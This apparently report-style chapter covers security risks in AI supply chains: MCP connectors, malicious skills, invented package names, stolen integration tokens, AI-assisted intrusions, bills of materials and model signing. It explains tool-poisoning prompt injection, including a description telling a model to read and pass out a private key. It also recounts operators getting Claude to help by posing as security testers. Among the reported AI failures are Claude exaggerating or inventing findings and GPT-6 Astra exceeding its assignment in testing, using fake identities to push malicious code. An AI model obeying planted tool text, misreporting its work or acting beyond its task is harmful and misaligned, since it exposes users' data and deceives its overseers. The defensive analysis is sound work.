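Developers once had to write separate software to connect each agent to each outside service. In November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets one connector work with many agents. The connector, called an MCP server, sends the agent's software a list of tools, which the software adds to the model's prompt. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a format for its inputs.

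An MCP connector can do harm both as a program, often with access to a mailbox or a customer database, and as a source of text that the model reads. A conventional software scan examines the code but was not designed to detect wording in the connector's description that might mislead a model.

Some connectors run on the user's own computer, where the agent's software starts them with a command. In April 2026, OX Security published an advisory about Anthropic's development kit for MCP, which ran any command it received. This is tolerable when a person configures their own laptop, but in a shared gateway it could let anyone allowed to add a connector run any program on the server. In the LiteLLM gateway, exploiting the flaw required a valid API key, and the fix restricted the feature to administrators.

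### Tool descriptions that carry instructions

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack it called tool poisoning. Its example was a tool for adding two numbers, whose description contained an instruction for the model to read a private key from the user's computer and pass the contents to the tool as an extra input, supposedly because the sum would fail otherwise. The user saw only a simple calculator. The instruction works like one hidden in an invoice, but the model may give it more weight because it is part of the definition of the agent's own tools.

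A poisoned tool can cause harm even if the agent never uses it. The descriptions of all available tools go into the same prompt, so an attacker could put an instruction in a currency converter's description to change the recipient whenever the model calls the email tool. Checking each connector separately would not reveal this unless someone also read the descriptions.

Zhiqiang Wang and colleagues tested 20 models on MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark of 1,312 malicious test cases built on 45 real MCP servers and 353 of their tools. The attack succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%, and every model refused in fewer than 3% of cases. Developers have since trained newer models to resist injected text, so these figures are a poor guide to current rates. They do show that the tested models did not learn to distrust tool descriptions from their general safety training.

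### Tools altered after approval

Most agent software asks the user to approve a connector only once. If the connector runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can later change the tools' descriptions or what the tools do without changing anything on the customer's machine.

Approving a local connector may not cover what the user thinks it does. In 2025 the security company Check Point found that Cursor, a popular AI code editor, tied approval to a connector's name and not to the command it ran. Someone with access to a shared project could add a harmless connector, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. The new command would run each time the colleague opened the project, without asking for approval again. Cursor fixed the flaw that July by requiring new approval after any change.

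The best-known malicious connector relied on the same kind of trust. Postmark sends email for other companies. In 2025, someone unconnected with it published postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send messages through Postmark. The first 15 versions worked as promised. In September, version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address controlled by the package's author. Koi Security, which discovered it, reported about 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that some 300 organisations were using the package, but it did not have a list of victims.

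A careful reviewer would have been right to approve version 1.0.15. Pinning that version would have prevented the theft, as would blocking unknown recipients at the company's mail server. Resistance to prompt injection would have made no difference, because the model made a legitimate call and the connector added the extra recipient afterwards. If the insurer's payment connector changed a payee in this way, the insurer's record of the model's tool call would still show the correct payee.

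### Skills, plugins and what registries contain

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent follows to do a particular task. Users download skills from public marketplaces much as they download phone apps, and a plugin may bundle several skills with the connectors they need. Malicious skills are hard to detect because a skill is supposed to instruct the agent. A filter can treat a command in a repair invoice as suspicious, but even a legitimate skill consists mostly of commands.

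In 2025, Mohammed Mehedi Hasan and colleagues scanned open-source MCP servers for ordinary security flaws and signs of tool poisoning. In January 2026, Yi Liu and colleagues analysed skills from two marketplaces using code analysis and a language model. Koi Security then audited ClawHub, the marketplace for the personal agent OpenClaw. Liu's group followed with a larger study that checked suspicious skills by observing what they did.

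| Survey | Sample | Finding | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 MCP servers | Ordinary vulnerability | 7.2% |
| Hasan and colleagues | The same servers | Tool poisoning | 5.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, January | 31,132 skills | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, January | The same skills | Strong signs of malicious intent | 5.2% |
| Koi Security | 2,857 skills | Malicious | 341 skills, or 11.9% |
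| Liu and colleagues, February | 98,380 skills | Malicious behaviour confirmed | 157 skills, or 0.16% |

The rates for malicious skills differ by a factor of more than 70, largely because the surveys counted different things. A scanner can flag a script that sends a file to an outside server, even though the script may be a backup tool working as intended. Liu's group found far fewer malicious skills when it required confirmation of what the skills did. That stricter method will also miss some malicious skills, such as one that appears harmless while being observed.

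A single campaign can also greatly change the figures for one marketplace. Koi attributed 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found to the same operation, which told users to install a password-stealing program presented as a prerequisite. In Liu's February study, one actor accounted for just over half of the confirmed cases. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk from any particular skill. A deployer gains more by choosing a few skills from known publishers and reading them. This is easier than reading a library's code because many skills are only a few pages long.

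### Invented package names

A language model that writes code sometimes tells the user to install a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who notices that a model tends to invent a particular name can register that name on a public package index and upload malware under it. The next person or agent to follow the model's advice will install the malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

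In "We Have a Package for You!" (USENIX Security 2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent packages. They gave 16 models programming tasks based on Stack Overflow questions and descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. The researchers extracted the names of the packages that the code installed, and also asked each model which packages the code needed and which would help with the task. They then looked up each name in the public indexes.

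The models recommended packages 2.23 million times. Of these recommendations, 440,445 (19.7%) were for packages that did not exist, with 205,474 different invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for openly available ones. These are minimum figures, because a name that an attacker had already registered would have counted as real.

An attacker needs an invented package name that will come up again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none of them for 39%. An attacker could therefore find good candidates just by asking a model common programming questions and repeating those that produced a false name.

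The researchers also fine-tuned one open model on valid package names, which cut its rate of invented names from about 16% to under 3% but made its code noticeably worse. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably invent fewer names in response to ordinary questions. A later study by Lukas Twist and colleagues suggests that the rate depends heavily on how the question is worded. One-character misspellings of a library's name led models to use a nonexistent library in up to 26% of tasks, and when the user asked for a made-up library by name, some models used it in up to 99% of tasks.

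Invented package names are more dangerous with coding agents, which may install the packages themselves. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido found references to a nonexistent JavaScript package, react-codeshift, in 237 code repositories. The references came from skills that a language model had written and people had then copied between projects. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could.

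Checking that a package exists gives no protection once an attacker has registered it, and a three-day cooldown on new packages fails if the attacker registered it months ago. It is safer to let agents install only packages that the organisation has approved. Whoever runs the code bears the loss, although the model's developer is better placed to reduce the number of package names the model invents.

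### Tokens stolen through an integration

Companies often connect an AI product to the systems where they keep customer records. Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, could read and update its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which runs customer databases for other businesses. Each customer had authorised this once, and Drift stored the resulting access tokens.

According to Salesloft, an attacker had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025. From there, the attacker reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens, then used them between 8 and 18 August to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. The security vendors Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler were among those that confirmed losses. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

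The attacker's requests carried valid tokens from Drift, an approved application, so they didn't need customers' passwords or two-factor authentication. The attacker also didn't need to attack the chatbot's language model or exploit a flaw in Salesforce. Customers could have limited the damage by giving Drift access to fewer records, accepting its requests only from Drift's own network addresses, or disconnecting it when they stopped using it.

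The attackers searched the stolen records for more credentials, including cloud keys and passwords. Many of the records were support requests, in which people often paste settings and error messages without removing the secrets. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the data taken from its account and replaced them all, although it had seen no sign that anyone had used them.

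## How generative AI makes attacks cheaper

The attackers who stole customer records through Drift then had to search the records for passwords. A language model can do that search and much of the rest of an intrusion.

In 2024 NIST cited reports that models could already find and exploit some security flaws, but it described AI "co-pilots" for attackers only as a future possibility. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since said that the best models of that time could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. By April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

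### A largely automated espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected spies using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

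The operators' software split each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude, using the same kind of MCP connectors that businesses use. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. Extracting and sorting a database took two to six hours of Claude's time and five to 20 minutes of a person's. Using the longer human times, each target needs half an hour of human attention, so one operator could handle 16 targets in an eight-hour day.

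In practice, Claude's share of the work would be lower than the estimated 80% to 90%, because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The estimate is also based only on activity that Anthropic could see on its own service, so any work the operators did elsewhere, such as building their software, would raise the human share.

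The operators relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools. Claude saved them labour but did not give them new techniques.

### Where models save skill and time

Scouting a network is slow and repetitive, so automation saves a lot of time. In the 2025 campaign, Claude catalogued hundreds of services and scouted several targets at once. When scouting takes so little effort, attackers have less reason to pass over small organisations. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that software for running attack agents lets intruders target more organisations and try more varied routes into each.

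There is less evidence about deceiving people. Models can write fluent, personal emails in many languages, but neither Anthropic's report nor CISA's alert measures how many more people fall for them. An AISI test suggests models can also attempt longer deceptions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes how OpenAI's model exceeded its assignment and attacked simulated open-source projects. It created fake identities and made useful contributions to gain trust before trying to get malicious code accepted. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it. Because the projects were simulated, the test doesn't show whether real maintainers would have accepted the code.

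Finding an unknown flaw in real software used to require a specialist. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on finding such flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top tier, "Elite". Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are a poor guide to how well a model will do.

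An attacker then has to exploit the flaw, recover from failed attempts and continue towards a goal. On Irregular's test of complete attack workflows, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to take over, to measure how well models move through a network. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The model starts with access to the network. For *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI built a harder range with stronger security and no planted route to success.

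| Range | Reported in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it |
| The Last Ones | May | A newer version of Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system | May | The newer Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

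With only ten attempts, chance affects the results. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones three times in the round shown above, but twice in the round described in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Chance can't explain the overall trend, though. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace.

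AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so the public would not get the same results from the released products. The earlier ranges had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalise models for setting off alarms.

In the 2025 campaign, Claude worked most independently when sorting stolen data. It searched databases, identified accounts with high privileges and ranked the material by intelligence value. Thieves have sometimes stolen more than they could read, which gave organisations some protection. Using a model to sort the data removes much of that protection, for example for an insurer with years of claims correspondence.

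### Attack software for less skilled criminals

The 2025 operators were well-resourced professionals who built their own software. A year later, attackers could download similar software. ARTEX, an open-source program that connects a language model to hacking tools, appeared on GitHub in August 2026. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) identifies its developer as the Chinese security engineer Li Puhua. The developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with ARTEX and later removed it, but copies and a commercial version remain available.

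The FBI (2026) warned in November that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once. In some intrusions, attackers went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Attackers used ARTEX to steal personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, attackers compromised a cloud backup service and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts. The FBI doesn't say how many of those attempts succeeded.

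Researchers also found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. This shows how far the program has spread, but some of the panels may belong to legitimate security testers.

CISA has responded to "numerous" incidents involving such software at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators, but declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Without totals, or figures from before these programs existed, it is impossible to say how many of the attacks would have happened anyway.

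### Running a model on someone else's account

An attack agent needs a model, and providers of hosted models charge for every request. At its peak, the 2025 campaign sent thousands of requests, several a second. Attackers can avoid paying through LLMjacking, which means using a stolen API key or cloud login to run a model on someone else's account.

A stolen account also helps to hide the attacker, because the requests appear in the host's records as coming from a paying customer, perhaps one with a long and respectable history. If the host notices the attack and suspends the account, the customer loses access to the model. The insurer could receive a large bill on the same day that its claims agent stops working, even though nobody attacked the agent.

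A stolen cloud login, like those taken through LiteLLM in October, may give the thief access to models that the owner has never used. An organisation can reduce the risk by disabling models it doesn't need and setting alerts for unusual use. A spending cap limits the bill, but a thief who reaches the cap can still leave the owner without service.

### Less time to patch, and more to patch

Publishing a security fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to find out what was wrong. A model can speed up both comparing the code and writing an exploit, which leaves customers less time to install the fix. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI's progress changes the risk for every organisation. The NCSC advises exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing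 patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

The FBI's three-hour figure supports the case for speed, but it measures how long an intrusion took once it had started. A patching deadline should depend on how soon after disclosure attackers begin to exploit a flaw, which the figure doesn't measure.

Defenders also have more patches to install because people are finding more flaws with AI. In autumn 2026, AI helped researchers discover widespread vulnerabilities in PHP, a language used to run websites around the world. In November, the start-up Calif used AI to help find a flaw in Java, which many large companies depend on. Oracle released a fix, and CISA urged organisations to install it.

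Hurried patching can itself cause disruption. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), describes a run of outages that November. Microsoft's email and workplace services failed on the 11th. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had problems within the week.

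The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer, and said AI was not the cause. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. Only the NSA's outage has a reported connection to AI-discovered flaws. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not come back up as expected after patching that followed the PHP alert. The NSA itself referred to "scheduled routine maintenance".

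These outages are therefore weak evidence that AI is making technology less reliable in general, though the NSA case shows how an urgent repair can take a system offline. Installing every patch immediately could stop the insurer's claims payments, so it should first test each one on a copy of the claims system, including urgent security fixes, which would be exempt from any cooldown. CISA recommends starting with the most dangerous flaws. If an organisation can't patch a system quickly, it should consider disconnecting it or adding other protection.

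### Whether defenders gain as much

Anthropic justifies releasing capable models partly by arguing that defenders need the same abilities as attackers. Its own investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign. More direct evidence comes from AISI, whose staff used several models over two weeks to search a test version of its research platform for configuration errors, and found and fixed several real problems. The discovery of the Java flaw also helped defenders, because it led to a fix for everyone who installs the update.

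Defenders have some advantages. They can give a model their source code and network plans, which an outsider would have to steal or reconstruct, and they don't need to trick it into helping. Developers can also make misuse harder. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to obtain prohibited cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who keeps trying may still get such help, and the 2025 operators succeeded by making each request look harmless.

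Refusals also offer little protection if an attacker can run a similar model privately and remove its safeguards. In AISI's narrower cyber tests, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched a leading closed model from February. In 2025, open models were six to ten months behind. AISI cautions that open models may not match the more recent jumps in capability as quickly. If they do match them as quickly, developers' safeguards will give defenders only a few months to fix the vulnerabilities that the newest models can find.

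After finding a flaw, defenders must write a fix, test it and install it on every affected system, while an attacker needs only one system the defenders missed. AI-assisted repair will probably first benefit large software companies and customers that update quickly. A hospital with old equipment, or an insurer whose supplier patches once a month, may become less safe because the discovery of a flaw also alerts attackers to it.

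The evidence on whether attackers or defenders have gained more is one-sided, because agencies record successful attacks but nobody can count the intrusions that early repairs prevented. From the available evidence, attackers seem to have gained more so far against organisations that patch slowly. That advantage may not last. CISA says the new software uses familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, so restricted permissions, divided networks and phishing-resistant logins still help. Defenders can also detect automated attacks by their speed, and CISA advises them to watch for sudden bursts of activity. Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign because of its sustained activity.

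## Checking what a system is made of

When Oracle released its Java fix, each customer first had to find out which of its systems used Java. That search is harder for generative AI because outside companies run much of the system, and a conventional list of software leaves out parts such as prompts and model weights.

### The inventory

The Generative AI Profile suggests that an organisation list its generative AI systems (GV-1.6-001). For each one, NIST suggests recording five kinds of information (GV-1.6-003). For the claims agent, they would be:

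- the source and version of the policy documents and other data
- known faults, from the insurer's own bug reports and from public databases of incidents and vulnerabilities
- the people who oversee the agent, and what they are responsible for
- restrictions on the data it handles, such as customers' medical details or licensed text
- the underlying model, its version and its "access mode", meaning whether the insurer reaches it through an API or runs it itself

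The access mode determines which other checks are possible, because the insurer can examine only files that it holds.

The five fields don't cover the gateway, the tools or the keys that each component stores. If the maker of the payment connector announced a break-in, the insurer could have a complete entry for the claims agent and still not know whether the agent used that connector. NIST suggests a separate list of third parties with access to the organisation's content (GV-6.1-007), but doesn't suggest linking the two lists. The insurer should add suppliers, credentials and permissions to each entry.

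An inventory lists only what the deployer's staff know about, so it will omit an AI feature that a supplier switched on in a routine update. It is also not evidence that a supplier delivered what it promised.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components, the components inside those, and so on. In July 2026, CISA and 17 partner agencies updated their recommendations on what it should contain. The update, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), lists 17 fields. Eight describe each component, including its name, producer, version, licence and hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file). The rest describe the SBOM itself, such as who made it and when. SBOM authors should also distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding.

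The list of components must be complete for customers to conclude that a flaw in an unlisted component doesn't affect them. An author can sign the list, but the signature shows only who made it and that nobody has changed it since. CISA suggests using tools that analyse the finished program to find unlisted components.

The two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now both cover AI. CycloneDX added entries for machine-learning models and datasets in version 1.5 (2023), and a model's entry can include its training method, test results and known limitations. SPDX 3.0 (2024) added an AI profile and a dataset profile. An SPDX entry can link a model to its training and test data and state how far the system acts without human involvement. With either format, the supplier still has to know this information and be willing to disclose it.

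The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of cybersecurity agencies from seven large economies, published voluntary recommendations on what an AI bill of materials should include. The 50 recommended elements cover the system, its models, datasets and infrastructure, its security and performance, and the bill of materials itself. Among them are the flow of data between components and the external APIs that the system calls. The group considered a separate element for a system's level of autonomy, which would help estimate the damage from a compromise, but decided against it. That is a serious gap for agents, because the same model can do far more damage with a payment tool than without one.

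There is also no separate element for prompts or agent configuration. Under CISA's recommendations, authors may omit files that aren't code, but may include configuration files that affect security. A supplier could therefore follow both sets of recommendations without listing the instructions that steer an agent.

These instructions spread between organisations much as software does. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files from a study of 10,008 public GitHub repositories. After allowing for repositories copied as a whole, 10.1% of the files were exact duplicates of files in independent repositories, and in about three-quarters of the matching pairs the two files belonged to different organisations. Developers had never revised 58% of the files after first committing them, though many of these may have been new. The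 software used to search for declared limits on permissions found them in fewer than 1% of the files, but it was unreliable. Madatha, who works for a technology company and has built a tool for managing these files, proposes a bill of materials for them.

### An entry for the claims agent

A shortened bill of materials for the claims agent might look like this. The names and hashes are invented, and a real list would use one of the standard formats.

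```
system: household claims agent, release 42
made by: insurer's build server, 1 December 2026 (signed)

hosted model:         name and version as reported by the gateway
  hash:               unknown (the host keeps the weights)
gateway:              outside service, version unknown
retrieval model:      policy-search 2.1
  hash:               9f3a...c27e
policy documents:     snapshot of 28 November 2026
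  hash:               41bd...08f5
  indexed with:       policy-search 2.1
system instructions:  claims-prompt.txt, revision 17
  hash:               d6e0...b914
tool definition:      issue_payment, revision 6
  hash:               2c58...7fa3
  supplied by:        payment connector 3.4.0
agent configuration:  claims-agent.yaml, revision 12
  hash:               a07b...e65d
  permissions:        read claims inbox, search policies, pay up to £2,000
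```

An ordinary software list would probably omit the last three entries. If the connector's supplier rewrote the payment tool's description after the insurer had approved it, the hash would no longer match, and the agent's software could refuse to load the tool. The hash would still match if the supplier changed only what its own servers did with each payment.

### Signing and verifying a model file

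The insurer runs the retrieval model on its own machines, so it can check the model's files by comparing their hashes with the published ones. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to construct another file with the same hash. But an attacker who can replace a model on a download page can usually also replace the hash beside it. A digital signature avoids this problem by linking the hash to the publisher's identity.

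The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released software for signing models in 2025. It can use Sigstore, an open-source signing service that spares publishers from guarding a permanent key. The process works as follows:

1. The publisher's software computes the hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights and the settings, and lists the names and hashes in a manifest.
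2. The publisher logs in to Sigstore with its release account. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links a new public key to that account.
3. The software signs the manifest with the matching private key, records the signature in a public log and discards the key.
4. The publisher releases the model together with the manifest, signature and certificate.
5. The insurer establishes which account should have signed the model, using a source other than the download page.
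6. The insurer's software checks that the certificate is genuine and names that account, that the signature matches the manifest, and that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.
7. It computes the hash of each downloaded file and compares it with the manifest. If a file is missing, added or altered, the software refuses to load the model.

The fifth step is easy to overlook. Anyone can open an account and put a valid signature on a malicious model. If the insurer's software accepts any valid signature, the check shows only that somebody signed the files.

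The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under the standards body OASIS Open, recommends verifying signatures after training, before deployment and while the model is in use, because an insider with storage access could alter the weights after the first check. The coalition also warns organisations against assuming that a model is safe because they built it themselves. If the insurer fine-tunes a model, it should sign the result and check it in the same way.

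A successful signature check shows that the files are the ones the expected account released. It doesn't show that the account's rightful owner controlled it at the time, or that the model behaves well, since a publisher can unknowingly sign a backdoored model.

### Build provenance

Build provenance is a record of how a file was built, including the source code, the build system and the other inputs. The SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades it. The first build level requires a record to exist, the second requires a hosted build service to create and sign it, and the third requires that service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing key. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends SLSA together with GUAC, a tool that combines provenance records and bills of materials so that staff can search them.

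Provenance can expose a package that an attacker built elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen password, because the package won't have a valid record from the official build system. It can't expose malware that comes through that system, as in LiteLLM's October release.

A model's provenance record can identify its training code, its datasets, the proportions in which the developer mixed them and any earlier model it started from. The coalition recommends protecting these records cryptographically, which makes later changes detectable but doesn't ensure that the records were accurate to begin with. For ordinary software, a customer can sometimes check the record by repeating the build and comparing hashes. Australia's cybersecurity agency and its allies recommend such reproducible builds for models too. This may work for the software that packages a model but not for the weights, because retraining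 would not reproduce them exactly.

### When the host keeps the model

The customer of a hosted model never receives the weights, so it cannot hash them. The G7 group recommends entering "unknown" for the hash. The API may return a version name, but this is only the host's claim, and an outside gateway can change the name.

The insurer can still test how the model behaves. Each week, it could give the agent a new sample of 200 invoices that staff have already checked. If the model normally misreads 2% of invoices, it will make about four mistakes. Assuming the errors are independent, ten or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so that result would justify an investigation. But if the error rate rose to 5%, one week's test would find ten or more mistakes only slightly more than half the time. The insurer would also have to protect the correct answers, since an attacker who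 could edit them could hide a change. The test would not reveal why the results had changed, and it would almost certainly miss a backdoor.

For high-security uses, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests signed model responses. If the host signed each response, the claims agent could detect a gateway that had changed a payment from £1,800 to £18,000. The signature would not prove which model had produced the response. Attestation, a cryptographic statement about the software that a machine has loaded, could give better evidence of this if it included a hash of the weights and the developer published the expected value. The customer would then know that the host was running the developer's published weights, but not whether the model was safe.

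### Model cards and system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents describing a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. System cards, which several large developers publish, are usually longer and cover the model together with its safeguards. Some include success rates for prompt injections.

The insurer can learn from a card which tests the developer ran, and whether any of them resembled the work of an agent that reads strangers' emails and makes payments. The results apply only to the version and settings the developer tested. A different system prompt, further fine-tuning or a gateway that substitutes another model can make them irrelevant. The developer usually chooses which tests to run and publish, so a card is better evidence of the weaknesses the developer admits than of safety.

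Many model cards leave out the information a security buyer most needs. A 2024 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face found that card writers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026), a newer study, reached a similar result for bills of materials. It scored 97,940 of them, which software had generated from model repositories. Required fields were 100% complete on average, and basic component information was also well covered. Most of the gaps were in metadata and in the information that should come from model cards. The perfect score means little, because the required fields provide only the basic structure needed to identify a model, and a completed field can still be wrong. The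 study covered models that other people visibly reuse, so more obscure models may have worse documentation.

Closed models are no better documented overall. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the questions and the set of companies between those years, so the drop doesn't prove that individual developers became more secretive. Training data remained one of the subjects companies disclosed least about.

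### Questions for suppliers

Buyers have to ask vendors about anything they can't inspect themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published supply-chain guidance for AI in October 2025, and seven agencies from other countries, including the US National Security Agency, joined it in an expanded edition in March 2026. The expanded edition, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) has published as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, pairs most risks with a question for vendors, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?"

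A supplier can answer that question with "We follow industry best practice", which tells the buyer nothing. A useful answer would name the account that signs the model and explain what happens when verification fails. The insurer might also ask the gateway operator which keys it stores and how it would find out if someone stole them. A completed questionnaire shows what the supplier was willing to put in writing, and its value depends partly on the buyer's contractual right to check the answers.

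The allied guidance and the Coalition for Secure AI's paper recommend most of the same basic measures: bills of materials, signatures, safe file formats, records of where data came from, and continued monitoring of suppliers. The coalition's paper is more prescriptive.

| Subject | Allied guidance | Coalition for Secure AI | Left to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Software and AI bills of materials, or equivalent | Also the filters, retrieval system, caches, tools and their settings | How much detail is worth maintaining |
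| Model integrity | Hashes or signatures, and a register of approved versions | Signature checks at three stages | Whose signature to accept |
| Missing provenance | Prefer trusted and transparent sources | Don't deploy the model | Whether a hosted model can qualify |
| Evidence from hosts | Review of security practices, with audit rights in the contract | Attestation, scan reports, access logs and outside assessments | What to do if the host refuses |
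| Behaviour | Tests before and during use | Independent validation and monitoring | What counts as a pass |

The coalition's rule on missing provenance would be hard to follow. Developers of closed models seldom give customers a full record of the training data, so a strict reading would exclude most hosted models. The allied agencies avoid this by letting each organisation set priorities from its own risk assessment, but a small insurer may not know how to do that. A reasonable compromise is to require full provenance for any model file the insurer runs itself, and to give fewer permissions to hosted models that lack it.

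The allied guidance also recommends models that can report how they reached a decision, such as reasoning models. These reports are weak evidence of what a model is doing, because they may omit factors that influenced its answer.

### When records shorten a response

These measures can easily become a formality. A supplier can produce a bill of materials once to win a contract and never update it, and the customer may store it without reading it. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will make such lists more common by requiring them for products with digital elements, but it can't make customers use them.

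CISA says that organisations with bills of materials can respond significantly faster to a new vulnerability, but gives no measured example. The best-known example used to argue for them is Log4Shell, a flaw that researchers disclosed in December 2021 in Log4j, a logging library included in a vast number of Java products. One US federal department told a government review board that it had spent 33,000 hours on its response. Better records would have saved only some of those hours, because staff would have had less searching to do but would still have had to install and test the fixes.

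The compromise of Mistral's official library in May 2026 is a more direct example of how a bill of materials can help. Any company with a current one could have quickly checked whether it used the library, although there are no published figures on how much time this saved.

A bill of materials would not have helped anyone detect the malicious LiteLLM release in October, because it would have listed what looked like a legitimate new version. Once the company had announced the problem, customers could have used the list to find which machines to disconnect and which keys to replace. The attacker began testing stolen cloud logins the same day, so a two-day search would have been too slow.

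The G7 group accepts that a bill of materials is not enough by itself and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Suppliers can also issue machine-readable notices stating whether a flaw in a listed component affects their product. These notices can save customers from urgently patching a product that isn't at risk.

The insurer can test whether its records are useful with a drill. Someone picks a component, such as the payment connector, and times how long staff take to name every system that uses it, the version each one runs and the credentials it can reach. The drill should be held outside office hours, without the engineer who built the claims agent. If staff have to call that engineer, the records are not yet good enough for a real incident.

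## Dependence on suppliers and the division of responsibility

An accurate bill of materials shows the insurer which outside parties its claims agent depends on. Those dependencies are a risk even if every component works as designed, because a supplier can go bankrupt, change its product or lose its permission to sell. The more suppliers there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them will have such a problem in a given year.

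### Many suppliers, and one supplier for many

Suppose the claims agent has 40 components, and each has a 1% chance of being compromised in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 get through the year safely is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

The insurer could reduce this to about 18% by removing half the components or by halving the risk of each.

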